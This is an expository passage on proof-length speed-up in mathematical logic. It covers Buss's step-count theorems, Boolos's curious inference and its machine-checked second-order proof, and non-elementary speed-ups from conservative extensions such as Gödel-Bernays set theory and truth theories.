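Buss requires only that the axioms be "weakly schematic". As *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* explains, a weakly schematic system is a schematic system that may also have all tautologies and all generalizations of axioms as axioms. A tautology is a formula whose truth follows from its connectives alone, such as A ∨ ¬A. A generalization of a formula is the same formula with any number of quantifiers like "for all x" in front of it.

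Allowing tautologies as axioms excludes some trivial examples of long proofs. One example is the sentence ¬¬…¬(0 = 0), with 2n negations. In a strictly schematic system, a proof with few steps depends only on the outer layers of this sentence. If n is large enough, we can replace the part below those layers with 0 = 0 or 0 = 1, whichever makes the whole sentence false, and still have a proof. A consistent system therefore needs more and more steps as n grows. But if all tautologies are axioms, three steps are always enough: 0 = 0, the tautology (0 = 0) → ¬¬…¬(0 = 0), and modus ponens.

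### The proof by self-reference

The sentences in Buss's first proof assert that they need many steps. For each j, let φ_j be the sentence:

*This sentence has no proof in Z_i with j or fewer steps.*

By the same argument as for G, if Z_i is consistent, any proof of φ_j in Z_i has more than j steps. PA can prove G by checking all the candidate proofs, but Z_i cannot prove φ_j this way, so a different method is needed.

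In a schematic system, Krajíček's bound on depth provides one, since it holds for all function symbols.

1. Suppose that φ_j has a proof in Z_i with at most j steps. Then it has one in which no formula is deeper than cj plus the depth of φ_j.
2. Z_i can define truth for formulas up to this depth, and it can prove that any sentence with a proof of this kind is true.
3. So φ_j is true, which means that it has no proof with j or fewer steps. This contradicts the supposition.

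Z_i can carry out this argument for each j separately, so it proves every φ_j. As with Con_T(n), this method cannot cover all cases at once. The terms in the proof can be arbitrarily large, since a definition of truth only needs to evaluate them. Weakly schematic systems require more care, because a tautology can have any depth.

Z_{i+1} derives "for all x, φ(x)" from Con(Z_i), where φ(x) is the general form of the sentences φ_j. Replacing x with the numeral for j then gives φ_j in a fixed number of steps.

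According to Buss, both the Π1 form of the sentences and the number k come from the theorem about polynomial equations. Once a proof with at most j steps is found, a calculation can verify it. So "φ_j has a proof with at most j steps" is equivalent to the statement that some equation p(j, y_1, …, y_r) = q(j, y_1, …, y_r) has a solution. The sentence φ_j states that the two sides differ for all values of y_1, …, y_r. The polynomials p and q are the same for every j, so one general proof in Z_{i+1} can cover all the sentences.

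Krajíček had already sketched a similar proof by self-reference for simple systems, using his bound on the number of symbols.

### The proof without self-reference

Buss's second proof avoids self-referential sentences and loosely follows a method of Richard Statman, who published an article in 1981 on speed-up by theories with infinite models. The general result, the Statman-Buss theorem, is the analogue of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem for proof length measured in steps. For theories of arithmetic, it can be stated as follows.

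*Let T be a theory with finitely many axiom schemes, and let α be a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. Then T + α has unbounded speed-up over T.*

The sentences can again be disjunctions α ∨ ψ, which T + α proves in three steps. We need theorems ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3, … of T such that no fixed number of steps is enough to prove all of them in T + ¬α. If T proved every α ∨ ψ_n in at most k steps, then T + ¬α would prove every ψ_n in a few more steps.

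A simple choice for ψ_n is the sentence E_n, which is ∃x ∃x … ∃x (0 = 0) with n quantifiers that have no effect. T can prove E_n by starting from 0 = 0 and adding one quantifier at a time. The following argument shows that no fixed number of steps is enough for T + ¬α to prove every E_n, even if all tautologies are axioms.

1. Suppose that T + ¬α proves E_n in k steps. Each scheme or rule displays only a few quantifiers, say at most c. Everything else in the formula fills a blank, and the scheme treats it as a unit. A tautology treats every formula that begins with a quantifier as a unit.
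2. The whole proof therefore uses the inner structure of at most ck of the sentences E_1, …, E_n. If n is large enough, there is some E_m whose structure the proof does not use and which does not occur in the single axioms of the theory, such as ¬α.
3. Replace E_m with 0 = 1 throughout the proof. Each line is still an axiom or still follows from earlier lines by the same rule.
4. The last line is now 0 = 1, preceded by n − m quantifiers that have no effect. So T + ¬α is inconsistent, and T proves α, contrary to the assumption.

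For T = Z_i and α = Con(Z_i), this gives unbounded speed-up of Z_{i+1} over Z_i, whatever function symbols the language has. None of the sentences Con(Z_i) ∨ E_n is self-referential, although the usual proof that Z_i does not prove Con(Z_i) uses a self-referential sentence. These disjunctions do not have the Π1 form of the sentences in Buss's theorem.

The example also shows that speed-up in steps can be unbounded even when the weaker theory's proofs are not long compared with the theorems they prove. PA proves Con(PA) ∨ E_n in only a few steps for each quantifier in the sentence, while the stronger theory proves it in a fixed number of steps, however long the sentence is. By contrast, PA's shortest proof of G is enormous although G is short.

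### Consistency statements measured in steps

Let Con^step_T(n) be the sentence stating that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n steps. Unlike Con_T(n), it rules out infinitely many proofs. Buss reports that the usual theories of arithmetic nevertheless prove it with a number of symbols polynomial in n. Unification limits the complexity of the formulas in a proof with n steps, so these short proofs can use truth definitions for formulas of limited complexity.

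Nobody knows whether T needs at least n^ε steps for these proofs, for some ε > 0, which is the open problem mentioned earlier. Friedman and Pudlák's argument for symbols relies on T's short proofs that a given string is a proof. There is no obvious counterpart for steps, since a proof with m steps may contain formulas of any size, and T may need a very large number of steps to check it. Buss says that this kind of consistency statement therefore does not seem to work for proving Gödel's claim. If Kreisel's conjecture is true for the axioms of T, no fixed number of steps is enough for all n, because "for all x, Con^step_T(x)" is equivalent to Con(T).

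The choice of axioms matters here too. Buss remarks that "this can fail for some formalizations of PA", and refers to Kreisel's conjecture and to a version of PA whose extra axioms are all the true equations that state the sum or product of two numerals. These axioms make Kreisel's conjecture false, since every product now has a one-step proof, but the lower bound still holds and has a fairly short proof.

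1. Let φ_j be the sentence "this sentence has no proof in T with j or fewer steps", where T is PA with the extra axioms.
2. Suppose φ_j has a proof with at most j steps. Then a certain polynomial equation has a solution, and T can verify the solution in a fixed number of steps, whatever j is. So T refutes φ_j in a fixed number of steps.
3. T therefore proves a contradiction in at most j + c steps, for some constant c.
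4. T can formalize this argument for all j at once, so it proves Con^step_T(j + c) → φ_j in a fixed number of steps.
5. If T is consistent, φ_j needs more than j steps. So Con^step_T(j + c) needs at least j steps, minus a constant.

For the usual axioms of PA, nobody knows whether a fixed number of steps is enough to verify every product, and this argument does not apply.

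## Boolos's curious inference

Most of the sentences used so far to separate strong theories from weak ones are about proofs, and the rest are contrived disjunctions. Boolos (1987), in *A curious inference*, instead gave an argument with five premises about a function and a property. The conclusion follows from the premises by first-order logic alone, but a first-order derivation would need far more symbols than there are atoms in the universe. A second-order derivation fits on a page or two.

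### The premises and the conclusion

George Boolos was a philosopher and logician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His inference uses a name 1, a function symbol s with one argument, a function symbol f with two, and a predicate D.

| | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | ∀n f(n, 1) = s1 | f(n, 1) is always the successor of 1 |
| (2) | ∀x f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x) | when x goes up by one, f(1, x) goes up by two |
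| (3) | ∀n ∀x f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)) | to get f(n + 1, x + 1), apply f(n, ·) to f(n + 1, x) |
| (4) | D1 | 1 has the property D |
| (5) | ∀x (Dx → Dsx) | if something has D, so does its successor |
| (6) | Df(ssss1, ssss1) | therefore f(5, 5) has D |

The words give the intended reading, in which the objects are the positive integers and s adds one, so ssss1 is 5. A valid inference must also hold in every other reading, whatever the objects are and whatever s, f and D stand for. For example, the premises allow a reading in which s takes the same value for two different objects.

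The premises also contain no principle of induction. Benzmüller and Kerber point out in *A Lost Proof* that with induction the conclusion would take only two steps, since (4) and (5) would imply that everything has D, and therefore that f(5, 5) has D. Without induction, there may be objects that no chain of successors starting at 1 reaches, and some of these may lack D. To prove (6), one has to show that f(5, 5) is not one of them.

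### The values of f

Premises (1) to (3) determine every value of f on the positive integers. Premise (1) makes each row of values f(n, 1), f(n, 2), f(n, 3), … start with 2. Premise (3) gives each later value in a row by applying the row above to the value just before it.

- In row 1, each value is two more than the last, so f(1, x) = 2x.
- In row 2, f(2, x + 1) = f(1, f(2, x)) = 2 · f(2, x). Each value is double the last, so f(2, x) = 2^x.
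- In row 3, f(3, x + 1) = f(2, f(3, x)) = 2^f(3, x). So f(3, x) = tower(x), a tower of x twos.
- In row 4, f(4, x + 1) = f(3, f(4, x)) = tower(f(4, x)). Each value is the height of the next tower.

| n | f(n, 1) | f(n, 2) | f(n, 3) | f(n, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | tower(65,536) |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | tower(65,536) | f(4, tower(65,536)) |

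So f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. Boolos warned readers not to confuse it with 2^65,536, whose digits would fit on a few pages. Taking the base-2 logarithm of f(4, 4) 65,531 times gives 2^65,536.

The number in the conclusion, f(5, 5), is much larger again. Starting with 2 and replacing the current number x by tower(x) f(4, 4) − 1 times gives f(5, 4). Starting with 2 again and making the same replacement f(5, 4) − 1 times gives f(5, 5). Functions of this type are named after Wilhelm Ackermann, who published one in 1928. They are computable, but f(n, n) eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function of n.

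### The direct proof

The obvious way to prove (6) is to work out f(5, 5) and then climb up to it from 1. Here is the same method for the much smaller number f(2, 2), written f(s1, s1):

1. f(s1, s1) = f(1, f(s1, 1)), by (3).
2. f(1, f(s1, 1)) = f(1, s1), by (1).
3. f(1, s1) = ssf(1, 1), by (2).
4. ssf(1, 1) = sss1, by (1).
5. D1 holds by (4), and three uses of (5) give Ds1, Dss1 and Dsss1.
6. By the equations in steps 1 to 4, Df(s1, s1).

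For f(3, 3), which is 16, step 5 needs 15 uses of premise (5). For the actual conclusion, it needs f(5, 5) − 1 uses, as Benzmüller and Kerber note, and applying the equations takes a vast number of further steps.

A direct proof, meaning one that applies premise (5) only to particular objects such as ss1 or f(s1, 1), must apply it at least f(5, 5) − 1 times, however cleverly its steps are chosen. Suppose one applied it fewer times. If we read all its terms as positive integers, there is some number m below f(5, 5) to which the proof never applies (5). Let D be the property of being at most m. Premise (4) is then true, and so is every instance of (5) in the proof, since only the instance for m fails. But (6) is false, because f(5, 5) is greater than m, so the instances used in the proof do not imply it.

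*Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) likewise gives f(5, 5) as the order of magnitude of the proof length in first-order calculi without the cut rule. The cut rule lets a proof use a lemma that does not appear in its conclusion, and most mathematicians' proofs rely on lemmas.

### How much lemmas can save

Lemmas shorten the proof because they can be general. A direct proof that 1,024 has D takes 1,023 applications of premise (5). But applying (5) twice proves the lemma ∀x (Dx → Dssx), which moves up two places at once. Applying this lemma twice proves another that moves up four places. The ninth lemma in this series moves up 512 places, and proving all nine takes 18 applications. Since 1,023 = 512 + 256 + … + 2 + 1, ten more applications lead from 1 to 1,024, for a total of 28 instead of 1,023.

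Lemmas with more complicated formulas can shorten proofs much more than this. *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) studies proofs that reach large numbers by the same kind of climb. The short proofs must have cycles in the graph of how their formulas depend on one another, and removing these cycles can multiply the number of steps by more than any exponential tower of fixed height.

Boolos therefore used a system that allows lemmas, the natural deduction system M from Benson Mates's textbook *Elementary Logic*, in which one can make assumptions and discharge them later. He proved that every derivation of (6) from (1)–(5) in M has at least f(4, 4) symbols. He called writing out such a derivation "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility" for any creature or device (quoted in Ketland 2022, *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*).

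The fall from f(5, 5) to f(4, 4) is small compared with the growth of f. A general theorem of proof theory limits how much lemmas can shorten a first-order proof. Removing the lemmas from a first-order derivation with N symbols leaves a direct proof with at most about tower(cN) steps, where c is a small constant. This limit is enough to derive a bound like Boolos's.

1. Suppose that (6) had a derivation with fewer than f(4, 4) symbols. Removing the lemmas would give a direct proof with at most about tower(c · f(4, 4)) steps.
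2. By the rule for row 4, f(4, 5) = tower(f(4, 4)) and f(4, 6) = tower(f(4, 5)). Since f(4, 5) is far greater than c · f(4, 4), f(4, 6) is far greater than tower(c · f(4, 4)).
3. But f(5, 4) = f(4, f(4, 4)), which is already far beyond f(4, 6), and f(5, 5) is larger still.
4. The direct proof would therefore have fewer than f(5, 5) − 1 steps, which is impossible.

The calculation shows that the shortest derivation in M must be much longer than f(4, 4). The choice of 5 matters because, if the conclusion were about f(4, 4) instead, the same calculation would give a lower bound of only about 65,536/c symbols, and anyone could print a derivation of that length. The direct proof would be impossibly long in both cases.

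### The short second-order proof

Second-order logic has variables for properties and a comprehension scheme like that of second-order arithmetic. Boolos used the scheme to define the collection of objects that can be reached from 1, and showed that applying f to members of the collection always gives a member of the collection.

Call a property inductive if 1 has it and the successor of anything that has it also has it. By (4) and (5), D is inductive. Now define N by

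N(z) ↔ ∀X (X is inductive → X(z)).

An object has N if it has every inductive property. On the intended reading, the objects with N are exactly 1, s1, ss1 and so on. N is inductive, because 1 has every inductive property, and if z has every inductive property, so does sz. The definition of N also supplies the missing principle of induction, since to show that everything with N has some property X, it is enough to show that X is inductive.

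Each definition in the proof requires one instance of the comprehension scheme.

| Property | Definition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| N(z) | z has every inductive property | makes induction available |
| E(z) | N(z) and D(z) | what the values of f should satisfy |
| M(n) | for every x with N, E(f(n, x)) | induction on the row n |
| Q(x) | E(f(1, x)) | induction along row 1 |
| P(x) | E(f(sn, x)), for a given n | induction along row n + 1 |

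The proof is a double induction, with an outer induction on n and an inner one on x.

1. N and D are inductive, so E is inductive too. In particular, s1 has E and ssss1 has N.
2. The aim is to show that f(n, x) has E whenever n and x have N. This means that everything with N has M, so it is enough to show that M is inductive.
3. For M(1), show that Q is inductive. By (1), f(1, 1) is s1, which has E, so Q(1) holds. If Q(x) holds, then f(1, x) has E. By (2), f(1, sx) is two successors further on, so it has E as well, and Q(sx) holds.
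4. Now suppose M(n). For M(sn), show that P is inductive. By (1), f(sn, 1) is s1, so P(1) holds.
5. Suppose P(x), so that f(sn, x) has E and therefore N. M(n) covers every object with N, so it covers this one, and f(n, f(sn, x)) has E. By (3), this object is f(sn, sx), so P(sx) holds.
6. M is therefore inductive. Since ssss1 has N, it has M, and so f(ssss1, ssss1) has E. Everything with E has D, which proves (6).

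The proof works with E instead of D because of step 5, where M(n) can be applied to f(sn, x) only once that value is known to have N. Ketland rearranges the argument so that only N appears in the induction. He shows that f(x, y) has N whenever x and y do, and uses just once, at the end, the fact that D is inductive.

The proof never calculates a value of f, so the size of f(5, 5) does not matter. Replacing 5 with 6 or 100 would lengthen only the part of step 1 that shows the numeral has N. Ketland wrote in 2005 that the proof fills less than a page without abbreviations. In the 2022 article he estimates a few pages for a version with every logical step written out.

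Of the five definitions, only N needs a quantifier over properties. The others are first-order conditions in terms of N, D, s and f. Benzmüller and Kerber consider replacing the quantifier with definitions added to first-order logic. The natural attempt would be circular, because it defines N(z) as "if M is inductive, then M(z)", using only the property M that the proof needs, and M is itself defined in terms of N. The quantifier ∀X avoids this because it ranges over all properties, including M, so the definition of N doesn't have to mention M.

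Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, argue that the cut rule would not make a short first-order proof possible, because the lemma needed quantifies over properties. This explains why Boolos's own lemma is unavailable in first-order logic, but not why other lemmas couldn't give a short proof. Boolos's lower bound rules out such a proof, since it applies to every derivation in M.

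### Checking and finding the proof by machine

The inference has become a standard challenge for programs that search for proofs. In 2001, Benzmüller and Kerber judged that automation was "very far out of reach". Provers for higher-order logic construct the properties they need by matching expressions that occur in the problem, or by trying out logical forms for a variable that stands for a property. The premises of Boolos's inference contain no such variables, so neither method can start. A person might notice that induction would make the problem easy, then look for a way to restrict the problem to objects for which induction holds. Benzmüller and Kerber knew of no program that could take that step.

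Checking the proof was easier. In *The curious inference of Boolos in MIZAR and OMEGA* (2007), Benzmüller and Brown encoded it for the proof assistants Omega and Mizar, programs that verify proofs whose main steps a person supplies. Ketland did the same in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in June 2022. One of his versions follows Boolos closely and has eighteen lemmas, while another follows his own rearrangement and has fourteen. He wrote the definitions and lemmas himself, and Isabelle's automatic methods quickly verified each lemma.

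Later that year, Benzmüller and colleagues reported that a person no longer had to supply the lemmas. They tested five higher-order provers, cvc5, E, Leo-III, Vampire and Zipperposition, with a limit of 300 seconds of computing time. Without help, the provers could not solve the problem. The researchers then added two definitions:

- ind(X) means that X is inductive.
- p(x, y) means that f(x, y) has every inductive property, or in Boolos's terms, that f(x, y) has N.

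They also tried a single definition combining the two, and stating the definitions as instances of comprehension. The table gives the computing time in seconds for the provers that succeeded.

| Help supplied | E | Leo-III | Zipperposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| two definitions | 13.8 | 231.0 | 85.7 |
| the same two as comprehension instances | – | 215.8 | – |
| one combined definition | 0.3 | – | – |
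| the combined definition as a comprehension instance | 0.2 | – | – |

The results depend considerably on how the definitions given to the provers are worded. Combining the definitions made E more than forty times faster, but Leo-III and Zipperposition then found no proof within the time limit. The provers' settings also matter, since a reviewer of the article obtained a proof from an earlier version of Vampire by adjusting its parameters.

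E's proof from the two definitions has 45 inferences, and its lemmas resemble Boolos's. One is that D is inductive. Another is that row 1 stays within N, meaning that the property p(1, ·) is inductive. The main lemma is that if p(x, ·) is inductive, then so is p(sx, ·), which corresponds to steps 4 and 5 above. E applies this lemma four times to get from row 1 to row 5, so it doesn't need M or the outer induction. However, its proof would need one more application for each further row, whereas Boolos's induction covers all rows at once.

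In December 2022, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues repeated the exercise in Isabelle (*Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*). They used Sledgehammer, a tool that passes a problem to several external provers at once. It timed out on the bare premises, but with the two definitions it got proofs from Z3, Vampire, Zipperposition, E and Leo-II on an ordinary laptop. Benzmüller and colleagues also tested a stronger lemma, that if p(x, ·) is inductive then f(x, y) has every inductive property for every y. Isabelle's model finder produced a counterexample, because y may lack N, so any correct proof has to keep track of which objects can be reached from 1.

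The provers still lack a way to invent the definitions. According to *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, they are built around cut elimination, in the tradition of first-order provers. The cut rule would allow any formula as a lemma, so avoiding it makes a search more manageable, but it also removes some short proofs from the search. The article proposes that whenever a problem defines a function by recursion, as (1)–(3) do, a prover should automatically introduce the two properties ind and p for it. It also suggests that machine learning might guide the choice of definitions.

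The 2026 article on teaching logic likewise reports that once a person supplies one definition, the provers find the remaining lemmas within milliseconds. It describes this definition as the notion of an inductive property, though the single definition in the 2022 tests also mentions f, which makes it a stronger hint. These tests cover programs that search within a fixed calculus, not language models, which can propose a new definition much as a person would.

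### One inference and Gödel's theorem

Boolos compared two logics on one inference, with no axioms beyond its five premises, whereas Gödel's theorem compares theories of arithmetic and does not give the proof lengths of any particular sentence. Boolos's bound has no unspecified constants, unlike the bounds for Con_PA(tower(n)), where we had to assume an exponent to get definite figures. But a result about one inference cannot show how the speed-up grows.

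Benzmüller and Kerber note that the inference belongs to a class of examples formed by replacing ssss1 with other numerals. Let the conclusion be that f(n, n) has D. The second-order proof grows by only a few steps each time n increases by one. For every n from 5 upwards, the calculation with tower(cN) shows that the first-order derivations have more than f(n − 1, n − 1) symbols. The speed-up on these inferences therefore grows faster than any primitive recursive function.

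The speed-up in Boolos's example still has a computable bound, and so does the speed-up of second-order logic over first-order logic in general. If second-order logic derives a first-order conclusion from first-order premises, the conclusion is true in every interpretation that makes the premises true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, it then has a first-order derivation too. So the search that gives a bound for two theories with the same theorems also works here. That search fails for PA and Z_1 because Z_1 proves arithmetical sentences that PA does not.

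The completeness theorem also guarantees that the enormous first-order derivation of (6) exists. Someone who has followed the second-order proof knows this without seeing any part of the derivation, much as PA has a short proof that Con_PA(tower(6)) is provable.

### What the inference implies about human reasoning

People can see that (6) follows from (1)–(5), but not by carrying out a first-order derivation, since no one could ever write one down. Boolos concluded that standard first-order systems are not a satisfactory idealization of how people recognize logical consequence, even when every sentence involved is first-order.

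The argument depends on how people recognize that the inference is valid. A reader may think that 1 has D, that D passes from each number to the next, and that f(5, 5) is a number, so it has D. This assumes that f(5, 5) can be reached from 1, which is what the double induction proves. A reader who has been told that f is a function on the positive integers is relying on information that the premises do not contain, and so correctly judges the inference valid without having established that it is. Boolos's conclusion applies more securely to people who have worked through the short proof.

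Ketland adds two examples that hardly anyone finds difficult. If 100 people are in a room, the street has 99 houses, and each person lives in exactly one of those houses, then at least two people share a house. If 60 million people each have exactly one national insurance number, no two people have the same one, and every number belongs to someone, then there are 60 million national insurance numbers. First-order logic can express both inferences without mentioning numbers as objects, by using a separate variable for each person or house. Ketland estimates that a first-order derivation for the people and houses would probably have more than 10^8 symbols. His computer took 21 minutes to prove a version of the same principle with a parameter of only 7.

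These examples support the claim about psychology, since people who call the inferences obvious are plainly not working through 10^8 symbols. But they show much less about what is possible. If the derivation is close to Ketland's estimated length, it would take up about 100 megabytes, and a computer could store and check it. Only Boolos's example has a derivation too long for any physical device to handle.

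Ketland is mainly interested in how we could know that such inferences are valid. Nominalists hold that numbers, sets and functions do not exist. The philosopher Hartry Field defended this view by arguing that mathematics only shortens our reasoning about the physical world, and that the same conclusions would follow without it. Ketland replies that for inferences like Boolos's, the proof without mathematics is too long to carry out in practice. The feasible proofs all involve assumptions about numbers, sets or functions, so he thinks nominalists have no acceptable reason to believe the inferences are valid.

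One objection to Boolos is that a first-order theory of sets also has the short proof. In ZF, for example, the variables range over sets, and the axioms provide the smallest set that contains 1 and is closed under s. The double induction then works in much the same way, with sets in place of properties. Ketland himself says that closure can be understood in either set-theoretical or second-order terms. First-order systems with suitable rewriting rules can also imitate higher-order proofs.

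This objection does not affect the lower bound on derivations of (6) from (1)–(5) alone, because the proof in set theory also uses axioms about sets. But it does limit the conclusion about psychology, because a reasoner who used only first-order rules but also accepted some axioms about sets could recognize the inference as valid in about a page. The example therefore counts against the view that people recognize consequences by using only first-order rules to derive them from only the stated premises. It gives no reason to think that human reasoning is second-order rather than first-order with additional assumptions.

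The appeal to set theory does not help a nominalist, since the axioms of ZF assert that sets exist. A better reply uses Boolos's own 1984 proposal to read second-order quantifiers over one-place properties as plurals, so that "there is a property X" becomes "there are some things". All five definitions in his short proof introduce one-place properties. On this reading, an object has N if it is among any things that include 1 and the successor of each of them. A nominalist who accepts that plural talk involves no commitment to sets can follow the proof, and Ketland's argument then depends on whether that view of plural talk is correct.

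## Extensions that shorten proofs without proving anything new

Second-order logic gives Boolos's inference a short proof, although first-order logic can also prove every first-order conclusion that second-order logic derives. Many pairs of theories are related in the same way. An extension U of a theory T is conservative if it proves no new sentence in the vocabulary of T, though it may have extra vocabulary. If T contains Robinson arithmetic, the size of the speed-up, measured in symbols, depends first on whether U is conservative.

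*If U is conservative over T, some computable function bounds its speed-up over T. If U is not conservative, no computable function does.*

The first half follows from the search used earlier on theories with the same theorems. A program lists the theorems in the vocabulary of T that U proves in at most l symbols, then finds a proof of each one in T. The length of the longest of these T-proofs is a bound for l. The second half follows from Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem, applied to any sentence in the vocabulary of T that U proves and T does not.

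The search also works when U is conservative only for sentences of a certain form. Le Houérou and Patey (2026) note in *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ⁰₃-consequences of RT²₂* that a program can then convert any proof of such a sentence in U into its shortest proof in T.

A computable bound can still be enormous. With Fuchino's formula φ(x) for the function tower(n), T proves each φ(**n**) but needs at least tower(n) symbols to do it. If we add all the sentences φ(**0**), φ(**1**), φ(**2**), … to T as axioms, the extended theory has the same theorems as T, but each φ(**n**) now has a one-line proof. The same works for any computable function, so no single computable function bounds the speed-up of every conservative extension. If we instead add the one axiom "for all x, φ(x)", the sentences φ(**n**) again have short proofs. But T does not prove this axiom, so for any computable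 bound, some theorem of T has a proof that shortens by more than the bound allows.

### What lemmas save

The cut rule, which allows proofs to use lemmas, is a conservative addition to logic itself. In 1934 Gerhard Gentzen showed that a proof with lemmas can always be converted into one without them. Every formula in the converted proof is part of the conclusion, apart from changes to the terms. Pudlak gives an example in which the conversion makes the proof enormously longer.

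The example uses a small theory with symbols for 0, successor, addition and 2^x, a few equations such as 2^S(x) = 2^x + 2^x, and a predicate I. Two axioms make I inductive, meaning that I holds of 0 and that it holds of S(x) whenever it holds of x. The theorem to prove is I(tower(n)), where tower(n) is written as a stack of exponentials. As with Boolos's inference, a proof without lemmas must apply the second axiom about I at least tower(n) times.

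To find a shorter proof, let I_0 be I, and define further properties one after another:

I_{k+1}(x) ↔ for every y, if I_k(y), then I_k(y + 2^x).

In words, x has I_{k+1} if adding 2^x never leads out of I_k. If I_k is inductive, three facts follow.

1. I_{k+1}(0) holds, because 2^0 = 1 and I_k passes from each number to the next.
2. If I_{k+1}(x) holds, so does I_{k+1}(S(x)). Adding 2^x twice never leads out of I_k, and 2^x + 2^x = 2^S(x). So I_{k+1} is inductive too.
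3. If I_{k+1}(x) holds, so does I_k(2^x). Take y = 0 in the definition.

For n = 4, the proof shows that I_4 is inductive, which gives I_4(1). Applying the third fact four times then gives I_3(2), I_2(4), I_1(16) and I_0(65,536), and the last of these is the theorem. Without lemmas, the proof would need 65,536 applications of the axiom. For n = 5, it would need 2^65,536, while the proof with lemmas needs only one more property. Each definition contains the previous one twice, but the device that keeps truth definitions short also works here, so the length of the whole proof is polynomial in n.

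No fixed number of nested exponentials can bound this increase, since the height of the tower grows with n. Logicians call such a speed-up non-elementary. The depth of the lemmas largely determines how much longer a proof becomes without them. Pudlak reports that if a proof has n symbols and its formulas have depth at most d, it has a version without lemmas no longer than a tower of exponentials with n at the top and a height proportional to d. In the example, each new property is nested inside the next, so the depth increases with n.

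The same reasoning produces inconsistent theories in which nobody could ever find a contradiction. One such theory consists of all true sentences of arithmetic, plus the axioms that I is inductive and that I(tower(2^100)) is false. Applying the axioms enough times leads to a contradiction. But if a proof of a contradiction had far fewer than 2^100 symbols, removing its lemmas would leave a proof that applies the axioms too few times to reach tower(2^100). Parikh studied theories of this kind in 1971.

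### Gödel-Bernays set theory

Gödel-Bernays set theory (GB) extends ZFC with variables for classes, which are collections of sets that may be too large to be sets themselves, such as the collection of all sets. Any condition on sets that quantifies only over sets defines a class. GB is conservative over ZFC. This is easy to see for the version whose axiom of choice concerns only sets. In any interpretation where the axioms of ZFC are true, the axioms of GB are also true if we take the classes to be the collections defined by conditions on the interpretation's sets.

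Pudlák proved in 1986 that GB nevertheless has a non-elementary speed-up over ZFC:

- GB proves Con_ZFC(tower(n)) with a number of symbols polynomial in n.
- In ZFC, every proof of Con_ZFC(tower(n)) has at least tower(n)^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0.

The second claim follows from the lower bound on proofs of Con_T(n). The first relies on an unpublished discovery of Robert Solovay's, a formula I(x) for which GB proves three things: I holds of 0, if I holds of a number then it holds of the next, and I(x) implies Con_ZFC(x). If such a formula also holds of every number below any number it holds of, it defines an initial segment of the numbers, which logicians call a "definable cut" (unrelated to the cut rule). GB can prove that each particular number belongs to the segment by counting up from 0, but it cannot prove the general statement that every number does.

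We can find such a formula by using classes to record which sets satisfy which formulas of set theory. Let I(n) mean that a single class records this correctly for every formula of depth at most n.

1. I(0) holds, because a condition on sets defines truth for formulas such as x ∈ y.
2. If a class records truth up to depth n, we can define truth up to depth n + 1 from it by a condition that quantifies only over sets. This condition defines a class, so I(n) implies I(n + 1).
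3. If I(n) holds, GB can use the class as a truth definition, as in the short proofs of Con_T(n), and show that no ZFC proof with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction.

GB has induction only for conditions that quantify over only sets. Since I(n) begins with "there is a class", GB cannot use induction to conclude from steps 1 and 2 that I holds of every number. If it could, GB would prove Con(ZFC) and would not be conservative.

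With Solovay's formula as I_0, the lemmas from the previous example and the properties I_1, I_2, … give GB a proof of I(tower(n)), from which Con_ZFC(tower(n)) follows at once. A careful count shows that the proof's length is at most a constant times n². So GB can shorten a proof whose length is a tower of height about √l to l symbols. Solovay showed in 1990 that GB can do essentially no better. ZFC + Con(ZFC) proves Con_ZFC(tower(n)) in about log n symbols, but it also proves a new sentence.

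ACA₀, a second-order arithmetic with restricted comprehension, is related to PA in a similar way. It has variables for sets of numbers, but a condition defines a set only if it quantifies over numbers alone, and induction applies only to sets. ACA₀ is conservative over PA, and the same method shows that it has a non-elementary speed-up over PA. Z_1, which does not restrict comprehension in this way, is not conservative over PA, so its speed-up has no computable bound.

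### Adding a truth predicate to PA

PA cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, but we can add a new predicate True(x) and axioms about it. In *Truth and Speed-Up*, Fischer (2014) asked when this shortens the proofs of arithmetical theorems, which depends on the axioms chosen.

| Axioms added to PA | New arithmetical theorems | Speed-up over PA |
|---|---|---|
| "True(φ) if and only if φ", for each arithmetical sentence φ | none | at most polynomial |
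| rules for connectives and quantifiers (CT⁻) | none | at most polynomial |
| CT⁻ and "every axiom of PA is true" | none | non-elementary |
| CT⁻ and induction for formulas containing True | Con(PA) and others | no computable bound |

Fischer proved the result in the first row by translating the proofs into PA. A proof with n symbols contains only formulas with depth below n, so we can replace True throughout by PA's definition of truth up to that depth and insert PA's proofs that this definition works. The definition has length polynomial in n.

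CT⁻ has general axioms, such as "for all sentences A and B, the conjunction of A and B is true if and only if both are true". No definition of truth up to a fixed depth satisfies these axioms for every sentence, so the same translation fails. In 2014 Fischer did not know whether CT⁻ had a non-elementary speed-up. In *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019), Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło showed that it does not. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm that converts any CT⁻ proof of an arithmetical sentence into a proof in PA, and proved the same result for two other standard theories of truth.

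Solovay's method works once "every axiom of PA is true" is added to CT⁻. Roughly speaking, the numbers n for which every PA proof of at most n symbols has a true conclusion then form an initial segment, and no PA proof of a contradiction has a length in that segment. CT⁻ alone can prove each axiom of PA true, but it cannot prove that all of the infinitely many axioms are true. If PA is replaced by a theory with finitely many axioms, CT⁻ can check them one at a time. Enayat and colleagues note that Fischer had shown that the speed-up over such a theory is non-elementary without any extra axiom.

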